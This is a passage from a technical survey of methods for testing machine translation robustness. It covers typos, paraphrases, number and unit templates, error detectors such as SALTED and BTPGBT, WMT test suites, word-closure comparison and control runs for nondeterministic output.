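Unrestricted replacement damaged the translation most, but it also damaged the source most. One replacement turned "Why do this?" into "Building do this?" Swapping letters was the only method that consistently averaged above 1 across the models and languages tested.

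In one successful case, the researchers scrambled letters in three words of a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits. The original and scrambled sentences had a similarity of 0.81, but the translation changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to ".. de plus." The loss was 0.84, which brought the sum of similarity and loss to 1.65.

Another case shows how chrF scores can go wrong. Swapping letters in the French for "was" and "July" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month, but its chrF score did not fall, probably because the reference also began with "This is". The chrF similarity between the two inputs was only 0.54, although a French reader would easily understand both.

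With chrF, the rule suits spelling changes better than paraphrases. "The physician examined the infant" and "The doctor checked the baby" mean the same thing but share few letter sequences, so the sum would rarely exceed 1 even if the system translated the second sentence very badly. For paraphrases, a tester should use human ratings of the inputs or a score that compares meanings. The rule also needs a reference translation, though only for the original sentence. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the sum separately, since the sum alone doesn't show whether the changed source kept its meaning.

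### Typos and noisy spelling

A typo is an extreme case of paraphrase because it leaves the writer's intended meaning unchanged. The right translation is usually that of the correctly spelled sentence, so a test can reasonably require identical output if a reader can still tell which word was intended. The tester should avoid typos in numbers and typos that produce another valid word, such as "form" for "from".

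Unusual spelling is not always a mistake, however. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) discusses posts by internet users, where a translator can either correct informal spelling or carry it over into the target language. For "sooo good", a translation that also stretches a word may be better than one with standard spelling. Before testing such text, the tester has to decide whether the system should correct informal spelling or keep it.

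Older translation models coped badly with typos. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural model trained to rate translations, and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained a typo. These are the results for swapped letters from English to German:

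| System | Score on clean text | Points lost with a typo in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small models, one language pair each) | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| NLLB (multilingual translation model) | 87.8 | 22.5 |
| Tower (language model adapted for translation) | 88.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 3.9 |

The four systems score within four points of each other on clean text, so an ordinary evaluation would hardly have revealed the difference in robustness. GPT-3.5 was less robust when translating from Korean into English, losing 20.9 points. Model size does not fully explain the results, because two multilingual models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters responded to typos very differently.

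Peters and Martins also tested social media posts for which people had written cleaned-up versions but no reference translations. They used a quality estimation model, *QE*, which scores a translation from the source sentence alone. If *x* is the clean post and *x′* the noisy one, the loss of quality is

Δ*QE* = *QE*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) − *QE*(*x*, *f*(*x′*)).

*QE* scores both translations against the clean post, so its accuracy on misspelled text doesn't affect the result. From English to German, the loss was 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. A tester can use the same formula for paraphrases by scoring both translations against the original sentence.

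The ranking of the other two systems depended on the requirement. By Δ*QE*, Tower was more robust than NLLB in all four language directions, meaning that its translations lost less quality. But when Peters and Martins measured how closely the wording of the two translations matched, NLLB did better in three of the four.

Newer open models still have some trouble with typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 of them, with up to 13 billion parameters, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). Their tool uses each language's keyboard layout to imitate human typos, for instance by replacing a letter with one next to it. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random typos.

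Realistic typos also did less harm than random ones. With typos in 70% of words, a Gemma model from Google scored 29.7 on translation when the typos were realistic and 24.2 when they were random. Testing with random typos can therefore exaggerate the problem users will face. Zhao and colleagues found that translation into English suffered more than translation from English. They suggest that typos do more damage in languages for which the models had less training data. Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026, so testers would need to measure those directly.

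### When the paraphrase is easier to translate

Rewording can also improve a translation. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simplifying the source text raised translation quality with every language model the researchers used as a translator. Replacing "dead to the world" with "fast asleep" would similarly remove the idiom that caused the error.

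*Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) gives another example, a rambling spoken sentence containing "x amount 30 days or whatever". Qwen3 30B, a Chinese language model, copied the English word "whatever" into its Chinese translation. A rewrite that repairs this phrase also removes the error that the tester wanted to find.

This makes average results hard to interpret. If rewording damages 20 out of 100 translations and improves another 20 by the same amount, the average change is zero. Tran (2026) calls free paraphrasing "confounded" for this reason in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 ways to change a text. In Tran's tests on multiple-choice questions, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" changed around 50 answers on each model but had almost no net effect on accuracy.

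*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found changes in both directions. Paraphrasing exam questions reduced the accuracy of two small language models by 6 to 10 percentage points overall, but turned some wrong answers into right ones. These two results concern question answering, so they are weak evidence of how often a paraphrase would change a translation.

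A tester should count improvements and deteriorations as separate findings. If the paraphrase gets the better translation, the system has mishandled the original, because it could have produced a better translation of the same meaning. The tester has to check that the meaning really is the same, or this conclusion doesn't hold. In a small trial with six source texts, the changes Tran had designed to preserve meaning did so in 67% of cases on average, as judged by a language model.

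The check is especially important when a language model writes the paraphrases. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, models that were simply prompted to rewrite a sentence changed nearly all of it, with a typical character similarity to the source of 0.09 to 0.19. If the translation then gets worse, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. Asking for one change at a time, such as a synonym or a switch from active to passive, makes the cause easier to find.

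## Filling templates whose correct translation is partly known

Tests that compare two translations can miss an error that appears in both. A template test, which applies CheckList's minimum functionality test to translation, checks only part of a sentence. The tester fills a slot in the template with a number, name, unit or currency and checks how the system translates that item. This can catch an error that the comparison missed, if the error is in the slot.

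"The tunnel is 3.5 miles long" has many possible German translations, but "3.5 miles" has only a few. A program can therefore pass or fail the output without judging the rest of the sentence.

### Building one template

Take the template "The tunnel is [NUM] miles long", with 3.5 in the slot. German uses a comma as the decimal mark, so the tester might accept "3,5 Meilen" and "3,5 mi". The program then searches each output for either of these:

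| German output | Result | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| "Der Tunnel ist 3,5 Meilen lang." | Pass | Yes |
| "Der Tunnel ist 3,5 Kilometer lang." | Failure | Yes, the unit is wrong |
| "Der Tunnel ist dreieinhalb Meilen lang." | Failure | No, "dreieinhalb" means "three and a half" |
| "Die Brücke ist 3,5 Meilen lang." | Pass | Only for the slot: the tunnel has become a bridge |

The tester can prevent the false failure in the third row by adding "dreieinhalb Meilen" to the list. The mistake in the fourth row is outside the slot, so no list of translations for "3.5 miles" would expose it.

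A simple text search would also pass "13,5 Meilen", because it contains "3,5 Meilen", so the program should check that a match is not part of a longer number or word. The output "5,6 Kilometer" gives the right distance, but it should pass only if the users want converted units.

### Testing numbers

Numbers suit this method because each has few correct translations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, tested four abilities:

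- whole numbers of up to ten digits, such as 914
- decimals, such as 3.28
- numbers containing words, such as "fifty-two dollars" or "100.01 million"
- separators, as when 123,456.12 becomes 123.456,12 in German.

For each ability, they took five sentences, such as "CNBC reported there were at least [NUM] cases worldwide", from Wikipedia and texts about COVID-19, and filled them with random numbers. Their program accepted different forms of the same number, such as 5, 5.0 and "five". They also read the failed translations to confirm that each was wrong.

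They tested two commercial services, which they call A and B, and a set of research models. The systems translated in both directions between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali. B did not support Nepali. For the other three languages, the average failure rates work out as follows:

| Ability | Service A | Service B | Research models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Decimals | 2% | 7% | 9% |
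| Numbers containing words | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Separators | 3% | 10% | 13% |

Numbers containing words were the hardest for every system. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (*wan*), so the system has to change both the digits and the unit to translate "10.01 million" as "1001 *wan*". The paper reports an average pass rate of 70.8% for this ability across all four languages, although its individual results average about 75%.

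A common mistake with separators was to leave them unchanged. A German reader would take an unchanged "12,230" to mean a little over twelve. The systems also tended to drop or add a digit when a number repeated the same digit several times.

Nepali, which has its own digits, caused far more failures. Service A failed on 82% of whole numbers when translating into Nepali, but on only 2% when translating from it. The research model for Nepali to English failed every separator test. Tamil, like Nepali, has relatively little training data, but its average failure rate was below 3% in both directions.

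In the six directions that both services supported, A passed 95.5% of the tests and B 90.4%. The paper's overall averages reverse that order, with 80.6% for A and 90.4% for B, because A's average also includes Nepali. Comparisons between systems should therefore use only tests that were run on all of them. The paper lists only 35 to 50 tests for each ability, so a single failure could change a rate by two or three percentage points.

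### SALTED searches ordinary text for known errors

Five sentences per ability cover very little of a language, and a system can translate a unit correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next. In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) therefore replaced fixed test sentences with up to a million sentences of ordinary news text, translated from English into German. They ran programs called detectors, each of which checked for one kind of error, on the translations.

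The first step in building a detector is to specify what a correct translation must do. For physical units, it must keep the unit. Raunak and colleagues count "16 km" as an error for "10 miles" because they don't trust translation models to do the arithmetic. A table lists the accepted German words for each English unit, such as "Fuß" and "Füße" for "feet". If the English sentence contains a unit and the German sentence has none of the accepted words for it, the detector reports an error.

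The first version of this detector had a precision of 72% in a sample of 100 reports. It raised false alarms on phrases like "several yards away", where German can naturally use "Meter". Restricting the detector to units that follow a number raised precision to 94%. Some of the remaining false alarms came from gaps in the table, which lacked "Morgen" for "acres", for example. After the researchers filled these gaps, all 100 reports in the next sample were real errors.

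Similar detectors cover currencies, words like "million", web addresses and numerical values. Two others check the whole sentence. The first reports missing content if too many English words have no counterpart in the German, with a limit of ten for sentences under 50 words. The second reports invented text, for example when at least five different sentences get the same translation.

In a final check on 250,000 new sentences and a different translation system, six of the seven detectors made no false reports. The seventh, for numerical values, was right in 62 of 67 cases. Some of the perfect scores are based on very little evidence, since the currency detector made only four reports and the detector for invented text made only one.

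#### What the detectors found

In January 2021, Raunak and colleagues used three commercial services to translate 100,000 English sentences into German. The detectors reported the following errors:

| Type of error | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 165 | 1 | 8 |
| Invented text | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Physical units | 46 | 6 | 15 |
| Currencies | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Words like "million" | 7 | 1 | 4 |
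| Web addresses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numerical values | 96 | 11 | 27 |
| **Total** | **318** | **25** | **54** |

One of Google's unit errors changed 6 feet to 6 metres in a reminder for students to stay apart. Such errors are too rare to show up reliably in an ordinary test set of a few thousand sentences. Microsoft, for instance, made six unit errors, or about one in every 17,000 sentences.

The true numbers are probably higher, because Raunak and colleagues accepted low recall in exchange for high precision. The unit detector ignores phrases like "a few yards", and it accepts a listed German word even inside a longer word. The table lists "m" as a translation of "meter", and almost every German sentence contains an "m", so the detector would rarely report a mistranslated "meter".

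An automatic quality score did much worse at finding these errors. The researchers ranked a million translations, including 100 with confirmed unit errors, using a version of COMET that needs no reference translations. Only three of those 100 were among the 100,000 lowest-scoring translations, compared with the ten or so expected by chance.

#### Using the detectors to change tests and training data

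The detectors can also check changed sentences. Raunak and colleagues replaced one unit with another in ordinary text to make 204,029 new sentences, and the detector found 4,503 new errors in a research model's translations of them. Swapping currencies exposed only 775 errors from about 1.2 million new sentences. Because the detector compares each translation with its own source sentence, two correct translations with different wording don't cause a false alarm.

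The researchers also used the detectors to remove faulty sentence pairs from a model's training data, which cut the data from 48.2 million pairs to 41.7 million. On a million test sentences, errors in numerical values fell from 1,000 to 429 and cases of missing content from 742 to 365. BLEU rose from 32.4 to 32.9. Unit errors fell only from 141 to 126, perhaps because filtering removes bad examples without adding good ones.

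They created good examples by replacing the units on both sides of correct sentence pairs. They then trained another model further on a mixture that included 10,000 of these pairs, and its unit errors on 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 4. The training units and the accepted test answers came from the same table, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved on units outside it.

### Letting a language model write the tests

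SALTED requires handwritten tables for each language pair. *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write both the test sentences and the lists of accepted translations.

The tests covered nine properties: whole numbers, decimals, large numbers such as "200 billion", physical units, currencies, names, web addresses, emojis and idioms. For each property, ChatGPT wrote varied sentences, each containing one example marked with brackets. A filter removed duplicates and sentences with more than one example, and the process continued until 1,000 sentences remained. For properties whose translation can vary, ChatGPT then listed as many valid translations of each marked item as it could, such as "kilómetros" and "km" for "kilometers" in Spanish. The system under test passes if its output contains any of the listed translations.

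Some items come up much more often than others. In the currency test, only about one sentence in twenty introduced a new currency. Ferrando and colleagues therefore calculate a pass rate for each item and average these rates:

*MPR* = (1 ÷ |*V*|) × Σ<sub>v</sub> (*p*<sub>v</sub> ÷ *N*<sub>v</sub>),

where *V* is the set of different items, *N*<sub>v</sub> is the number of sentences containing item *v*, and *p*<sub>v</sub> is the number of those that pass. If a system passes all 90 sentences with "USD" and fails all ten with "BRL", the Brazilian currency, its ordinary pass rate is 90% but its *MPR* is only 50%.

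#### How accurate the lists were

Ferrando and colleagues checked the lists for Spanish by reading samples of 100 passes and 100 failures. They found few mistakes for most properties, but for units, large numbers and currencies, ChatGPT had left out valid translations, so many correct outputs failed. After the researchers added the missing translations and removed wrong ones, a new sample contained almost no mistakes. Pass rates rose for all systems, but their ranking stayed roughly the same. Uncorrected lists may therefore be good enough for comparing systems, but not for estimating how often a system fails.

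Idioms have too many possible translations to list. Instead, ChatGPT wrote one translation with the right meaning and one literal translation, and a program checked which was closer in meaning to some part of the output. From English to German, 59 of 100 passes and 16 of 100 failures were wrong. The commercial system the researchers tested had a pass rate of about 43% on German idioms. If the same error rates apply to it, its true pass rate is closer to 27%. The researchers suspect that some test sentences contained both the idiom and an explanation of it, which would confuse the comparison.

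#### What the tests revealed

The researchers tested open models and the unnamed commercial system on translation from English into German, Spanish and Japanese. These are some of the Spanish results, with the 95% confidence interval for each pass rate:

| Measure | NLLB, 600 million parameters | NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET score on a general test set | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
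| Decimals | 62–67% | 40–45% | 72–76% |
| Whole numbers | 94–97% | 94–96% | 84–88% |
| Physical units | 92–96% | 93–97% | 95–99% |
| Emojis | 4–6% | 5–8% | 100% |

The larger NLLB model has a better COMET score than the smaller one, but it failed far more often on decimals. The open models did badly on emojis because most emojis are missing from their vocabulary. One small model translated parts of web addresses, turning "scientificjournal" into "cientificojournal".

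The commercial system did worst on whole numbers because it wrote figures like "12,577" with a comma, which is standard in Mexico but not in Spain. These failures, and some of those on decimals, may only mean that the list was for the wrong country. In Japanese, the commercial system passed only 17–21% of the tests with large numbers, fewer than any open model. The researchers checked the lists by hand only for Spanish, so missing translations may partly explain the Japanese result.

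### BTPGBT edits the sentence and its reference together

A slot test can't detect errors elsewhere in the sentence, which would take a full reference translation. Wu, Liu and Yeung (2023), in *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, make one for each changed sentence by editing the original's reference. Fadaee and Monz had done this for simple edits such as changing a number. Wu and colleagues' tool, BTPGBT, uses ChatGPT and can replace many kinds of words and phrases:

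1. A word-alignment program matches the words of an English sentence to those of its Chinese reference.
2. The tool chooses a word or phrase whose Chinese counterpart is a single unbroken piece of text, and blanks out both.
3. ChatGPT fills the gap in the English sentence, then fills the gap in the Chinese one to match.
4. It adjusts the wording if necessary to make the sentences fluent.

For example, "Russia" becomes "Turkey" in "This Arab state plans to boost trade with Russia", and the Chinese reference changes in the same way.

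The tool then scores both translations with COMET. If *q* is the score of the original's translation and *q′* is the score of the changed sentence's translation, the system passes if

*q* ≥ 0.8 and |*q* − *q′*| ≤ 0.05.

The system passes with scores of 0.87 and 0.84 but fails with 0.87 and 0.79. It also fails if the second translation is much better than the first, or if the first scored below 0.8, though neither case shows a problem with the changed sentence. A short but serious error may still pass because, as Raunak and colleagues found, COMET can fail to detect a wrong unit.

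#### Checking the edited references

Three annotators rated 200 of the new sentence pairs from 1 to 3. For fluency, the new English sentences scored 2.93 and the originals 2.96, while the new Chinese references scored 2.83 and the originals 2.90. For how completely the Chinese conveyed the English, the new references scored 2.85 and the originals 2.83. The new references scored only 2.44 on this measure when the researchers filled the gaps with two older models instead of ChatGPT.

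They also checked how well BTPGBT detects errors by reading Google's translations of sentences changed from 100 originals. The tool had a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 71.7%, which would fit finding 38 of 53 faulty translations and raising eight false alarms. The sample is small, but few studies of this kind measure recall.

#### Results for six systems

Wu and colleagues tested English-to-Chinese translation by six systems in 2023, using 20,540 changed sentences with no restriction on the type of word replaced:

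| System | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| DeepL | 89.7% |
| Google | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT | 86.5% |
| Microsoft | 86.3% |
| Tencent | 86.0% |
| Transformer (research model) | 69.4% |

In separate tests for different types of word, the systems' average pass rates were lowest (83% to 84%) when the edit replaced an adverb, a preposition or a verb. The highest average pass rate was 90%, for a mixed group in which almost all the edits replaced one number with another.

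Most of the errors were outside the changed words. For edits to adjectives, verbs and names, only 4% to 17% of the faulty translations by Google, DeepL and ChatGPT had the error in the changed word. One original sentence described Boris Johnson as "teetering on the edge of favour" with members of parliament. When "balancing" replaced "teetering", DeepL left out "on the edge of favour". A slot test that checked only for a correct translation of "balancing" would have passed this output.

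The choice of thresholds affects some of the rankings, although Wu and colleagues say it does not affect their conclusions. For edits to verbs, DeepL came first and ChatGPT third when the two scores could differ by up to 0.05, but they swapped places when the limit was 0.11. The top systems are too close for this test to separate them reliably. ChatGPT also wrote the references, which may have favoured its own translations.

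### Test suites at WMT

Each year, WMT invites researchers to submit test suites, collections of source texts that focus on particular problems. The systems in the main comparison translate these texts, and the team behind each suite scores the results in its own way. WMT (2025) gave that year's round the motto "Help us break LLMs vol. 2". WMT lists six papers on test suites in the proceedings, on subjects including gender bias in first-person sentences, legal texts in Hindi and sports terminology.

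One of the six covers translation from English into Russian. Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, used 465 test items, each aimed at a specific difficulty. Like a template test, their test checks mainly one feature of each sentence, but linguists wrote or selected every sentence individually. One such sentence is "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow", which has no word-for-word equivalent in Russian.

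For each item, the team had patterns of correct and incorrect translations, many of them taken from the output of earlier systems. The patterns still left 45% of the outputs undecided, and people had to judge those, partly because newer systems vary their wording more. For example, 33 of the 42 systems wrote Russian forms like "kupil(a)", which covers both the masculine and the feminine of "bought". Systems had not done this consistently in earlier years.

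The paper compares ten of the best systems. Claude 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT got between 89.4% and 91.9% of the items right, and four others, including Google's Gemini, did better. On average, the ten systems scored lowest on multi-word expressions (80.4%) and highest on ambiguous words (97.0%), with which eight systems made no mistakes.

The ranking differed in places from WMT's official human evaluation. Yandex's system rose from between eighth and tenth place to the top group, while Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from second place to the middle group. Some categories are probably too small for a ranking. In one that tests verb meanings, the scores include 42.9%, 71.4% and 100%, which equal 3/7, 5/7 and 7/7, so the category may have only seven items, each worth about 14 percentage points.

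For the conference in October 2026, WMT (2026) explicitly allowed teams to use language models to write and score their test suites. Teams could also attach an instruction to each item. A tester can therefore tell the system to keep distances in miles, so that a conversion to kilometres counts as a failure. The 2026 programme, as published by Machine Translate, includes KUEST, a test suite for the Korean used in games.

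Standard test sets have become easier for the best systems. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 report on a translation model from Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 WMT test set as mostly solved and the 2026 set as much harder. Collections of difficult sentences will also need regular replacement.

### Control against naturalness

Filling slots automatically can produce absurd sentences. Raunak and colleagues started with a sentence about plesiosaur teeth about 43 mm long, and their program replaced "mm" with "feet", making the teeth about 43 feet long. A system that changes "feet" back to a small unit has made an error, but users would rarely enter such a sentence. Testers can avoid such sentences by limiting the range of numbers for each unit.

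Simple templates can also make systems look better than they are, as the recombination tests by Dankers and colleagues showed.

Ordinary text avoids both problems but gives the tester no control over what appears in it. A million sentences may contain hundreds of errors with "feet" and none with a rare currency. *TACTICS* (2026) selects sentences from existing text to cover a list of features derived from a translation style guide. This gives the tester natural sentences and a planned range of difficulties, as long as the text contains examples of each.

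Sentences written by a language model are somewhere in between. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, for most of the properties, about 60% of the three-word sequences in new sentences had not appeared before, even after 500 sentences. But the model also chose the items, and it kept reusing a small set of currencies, units and names, so a tester who needs rare items should supply them.

Filling one template with 1,000 numbers tests only one sentence. If the system mishandles that sentence, all 1,000 tests may fail because of a single fault. Testers learn more by putting each item into several sentences and arranging the results in a grid. If "acres" fails in every sentence, the system probably can't translate the word. If every unit fails in the same sentence, the sentence is more likely the cause. If "acres" fails in only one sentence, and other units pass there, the error depends on the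 combination, which a tester using a single template would miss.

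## Deciding whether two translations really conflict

Unlike a template test, a test that compares two translations has no known answer to check them against. Its result therefore depends as much on how the tool compares the translations as on how it changed the input.

### Text, structure and meaning

CAT, Purity and PatInv compare the text of the translations, which is fast and needs no parser. With CAT and Purity, however, two correct synonyms look like a conflict. PatInv reports an error only when the two translations are identical, so a single synonym anywhere in the second translation hides the error.

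SIT and CIT compare grammatical structure. Synonyms usually leave the structure alone, but so does a wrong noun in place of the right one.

Comparing meaning, as FairMT does, should avoid both problems. But one wrong word may hardly change the score for a whole sentence, as Cao and colleagues found with "at least" and "at most".

Xie and colleagues worked out why four of these tools made mistakes on Google's English-to-Chinese translations, which they collected in February 2023:

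| Tool | Causes of false alarms | Causes of missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| SIT | One score for the whole sentence: 48.0% | Same structure, different meaning: 52.9%; one score for the whole sentence: 41.2% |
| CAT | Unrecognised synonyms: 72.5%; one score for the whole sentence: 40.6% | One score for the whole sentence: 100% |
| Purity | Unrecognised synonyms: 88.2% | No link between matching parts: 42.9% |
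| CIT | Not reported | Same structure, different meaning: 68.3%; no link between matching parts: 31.7% |

The percentages for the causes of CAT's false alarms add up to more than 100% because one false alarm can have two causes. Some percentages are based on few cases. SIT's 52.9% is nine of 17 misses, while CAT's 72.5% is 50 of 69 false alarms.

A single score for the whole sentence is unreliable because it drops a lot when a clause moves, which does no harm, but only a little when one word is mistranslated, which may ruin the sentence. It also matters that neither Purity nor CIT tracks which English words each piece of a translation came from.

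Switching to a model trained to recognise errors doesn't necessarily solve the synonym problem. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector for invented content in Sinhala-to-English translations that still flags "said" where the reference has "stated". Its training labels came partly from matching words against a reference, which can mark a correct synonym as an error, and the detector learned to do the same. It can also flag words that English grammar requires but colloquial Sinhala leaves out, such as the subject of a sentence.

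### Word closures

Xie and colleagues' own method links the parts that should match before comparing them. It groups the words of the original sentence, the changed sentence and their translations into word closures. The words in a closure are connected by alignments, directly or through other words, and none is aligned with a word outside the closure.

The method runs a word-alignment program called AWESOME to link the words in each sentence to those in its translation. It also links each unchanged word in the original to the same word in the changed sentence. It then builds a group by starting with one word, adding every word linked to it, then every word linked to those, until there are none left to add. It starts a new group with the next ungrouped word.

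#### The "maintenance costs" example

One of the test sentences said that most policies would offer "the maintenance costs of the building during the pandemic". The changed sentence had "holiday" instead of "pandemic". Bing translated "maintenance costs" as two Chinese words, *weihu chengben*, in the first sentence and as *weihufeiyong* in the second, which the software treats as a single word. The group grows like this:

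| Word added | Where it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "maintenance" | Original sentence | Starting point |
| "maintenance" | Changed sentence | Same word as in the original |
| *weihu* | First translation | Translates "maintenance" |
| *weihufeiyong* | Second translation | Translates "maintenance" |
| "costs" | Changed sentence | *Weihufeiyong* also translates "costs" |
| "costs" | Original sentence | Same word as in the changed sentence |
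| *chengben* | First translation | Translates "costs" |

Another round adds nothing, so the group is complete. The method compares *weihu chengben* with *weihufeiyong*, finds them close enough in meaning, and passes the group. A text comparison would have shown that *chengben* was missing from the second translation.

The pair does contain a real conflict. Bing translated "policies" as *baodan*, an insurance policy, in the first sentence and as *zhengce*, a political policy, in the second. These two words are in a group of their own, so no other words reduce the difference between them, and the method reports them. PatInv passed the pair because the translations were not identical.

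PatInv's changes are supposed to alter the meaning, so the method also compares the translations of "pandemic" and "holiday" and would report a violation if they were too similar. It skips groups that contain only function words, such as "in".

#### Measuring meaning and matching leftovers

Xie and colleagues recommend comparing two pieces of translation using both WordNet, a database of synonyms, and vectors from BERT. The method reports a conflict only if neither source indicates that the pieces are similar.

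Some words have no partner after the grouping, either because the alignment program missed a link or because the system omitted or invented something. The method deals with them in four steps:

1. Collect the leftover words from each translation, ignoring function words.
2. Score the similarity of every leftover word in one translation to every leftover word in the other.
3. Starting with the highest score, match words that are above the threshold and still free.
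4. Report any word that remains unmatched.

In the pair where one translation had "removed from shelves" and the other "delete list", the leftovers were the Chinese words for "the US" and "company" in the first translation, and for "company" and "list" in the second. The two instances of "company" match, so the method reports "the US", which Google had added, and "list". SIT had passed this pair with a distance of 2.

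#### When the alignment program makes a mistake

AWESOME often links a word to only part of its translation. "January" is two words in Chinese, *1* and *yuefen*, and the program linked only the first. Xie and colleagues repair this by finding the smallest phrase in the parse tree that contains the unlinked word, and linking that word to whatever its neighbours in the phrase translate. They don't do this in verb phrases, which can contain too many unrelated words.

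A second repair combines the links from both translations. "Easier" is *geng rongyi* in Chinese, literally "more easy", but the program had linked it only to *geng* in one translation and only to *rongyi* in the other. When a word occurs once in each translation, the repair gives both occurrences all the links that either has. This restores missing links but also copies wrong ones.

Missing links do limited damage, because the leftover step can still match the words. Wrong links are harder to correct. They merge groups that should be separate, and in a large group one mistranslated word may again have too little weight to lower the score.

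The similarity scores cause other mistakes. In one pair of English translations, "In the eyes of" and "been seen by" meant the same in context but scored only 0.64. The best threshold for most kinds of change in that translation direction was 0.65 or 0.66, so the pair fell just short and was wrongly flagged as a conflict. In Chinese, the words for "mink" and "mink fur" scored 0.80 and passed, although the two translations should have referred to the same thing.

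The method also doesn't capture how the groups relate to each other. Like SIT, it would miss a swap of the dog and the cat in "The dog chased the cat", because every word still has a match. To check who did what to whom, a tester would need to compare labelled links between particular words, such as "dog" as the subject of "chased".

#### Why not compare clauses, phrases or single words?

Comparing clauses, phrases or single words would avoid the work of building groups, but these units rarely correspond between translations. Each translation in the "maintenance costs" example is a single clause, and the two clauses can't be equivalent because one mentions a pandemic and the other a holiday. Of the five phrases in the first translation and four in the second, only the phrases for "most policies" correspond. Matching single words fails for *weihufeiyong*, which corresponds to two words in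 the other translation.

Xie and colleagues tried all four units on the combined output of Google, Bing and Youdao. These are the F1 scores, with each simpler unit at its best threshold:

| Change made to the sentence | Closure, into Chinese | Clause | Phrase | Word | Closure, into English | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT's | 70.3% | 32.3% | 42.6% | 55.0% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| CAT's | 70.6% | 32.5% | 40.7% | 50.1% | 65.2% | 61.5% |
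| Purity's | 69.8% | 51.7% | 62.4% | 57.7% | 69.7% | 64.5% |
| CIT's | 68.4% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 53.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| PatInv's | 69.4% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 47.1% | 70.3% | 66.7% |

Comparing phrases flagged 802 of PatInv's 822 pairs of Chinese translations, so it was useless as a test on those pairs. Comparing phrases worked better when one sentence had extra words but was otherwise identical to the other.

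For English, comparing single words came within about six percentage points of comparing word closures in every row. English puts spaces between words, whereas software has to split Chinese text into words and may split the two translations differently. A tester could therefore compare aligned words in English output and lose little. For Chinese, Japanese or Thai, grouping words into closures is worthwhile, and it took the researchers' program less than a second per pair.

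### How much translations vary by chance

A conflict may also have nothing to do with the edit. A language model picks each next word according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely word and so produce the same translation every time. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word is picked, which then affects the rest of the text. Zheng and colleagues also warn that very low temperatures do not guarantee repeatable output.

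*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that when the temperature is above zero, rounding differences have almost no effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Two equally good synonyms are likely to fall in that middle range, so chance will often swap one for the other, which a text comparison can wrongly flag as a conflict. Such swaps are more likely in longer outputs.

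Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, measured how much repeated translations vary. They had 22 systems, mostly open language models, translate each English sentence into Chinese ten times at a temperature of 0.5. They scored each translation by adding up its distinct words' shares of all the words in the ten translations. Identical translations score 1. Two translations "A B C" and "A B D", where each letter is a word, score 2/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 0.83 each. By this measure the wording varied by at least 5% for every system and by more than 10% for most. Scores for meaning mostly stayed within ten percentage points of those for the single most likely translation, but they fell as the temperature rose.

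Average quality is a poor guide to this variation because it can stay the same even if half the sentences come out differently. *M-GATE* (2026) compared temperature zero with the default setting on about 600 translations for each of five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed by no more than 0.005, while Grok 4.3 scored 0.033 lower and Qwen 3.6 Max 0.040 lower at the default setting.

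### Control runs

A control run shows how many conflicts to expect when the sentence hasn't been edited. The tester translates the original sentence twice and the changed sentence once, then compares the two translations of the original with each other and one of them with the translation of the changed sentence, using the same tool and threshold for both comparisons.

Suppose 200 sentences give these results:

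| | Original and changed conflict | Original and changed agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original runs conflict | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| The two original runs agree | 32 | 138 | 170 |
| **Total** | **50** | **150** | **200** |

Without the control, the tester would report a violation rate of 25%, but 15% of the sentences conflict with themselves, so the edit accounts for only about ten percentage points. If the edit made no difference, the 44 sentences that conflict in just one comparison should split about evenly between the two comparisons. A split as uneven as 32 to 12 would then occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

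TransRepair ignores one local difference between translations to allow for the replaced word. The tester should switch this allowance off for the control run, where no word is replaced. Otherwise the tool would ignore a chance difference and make the system look more consistent than it is.

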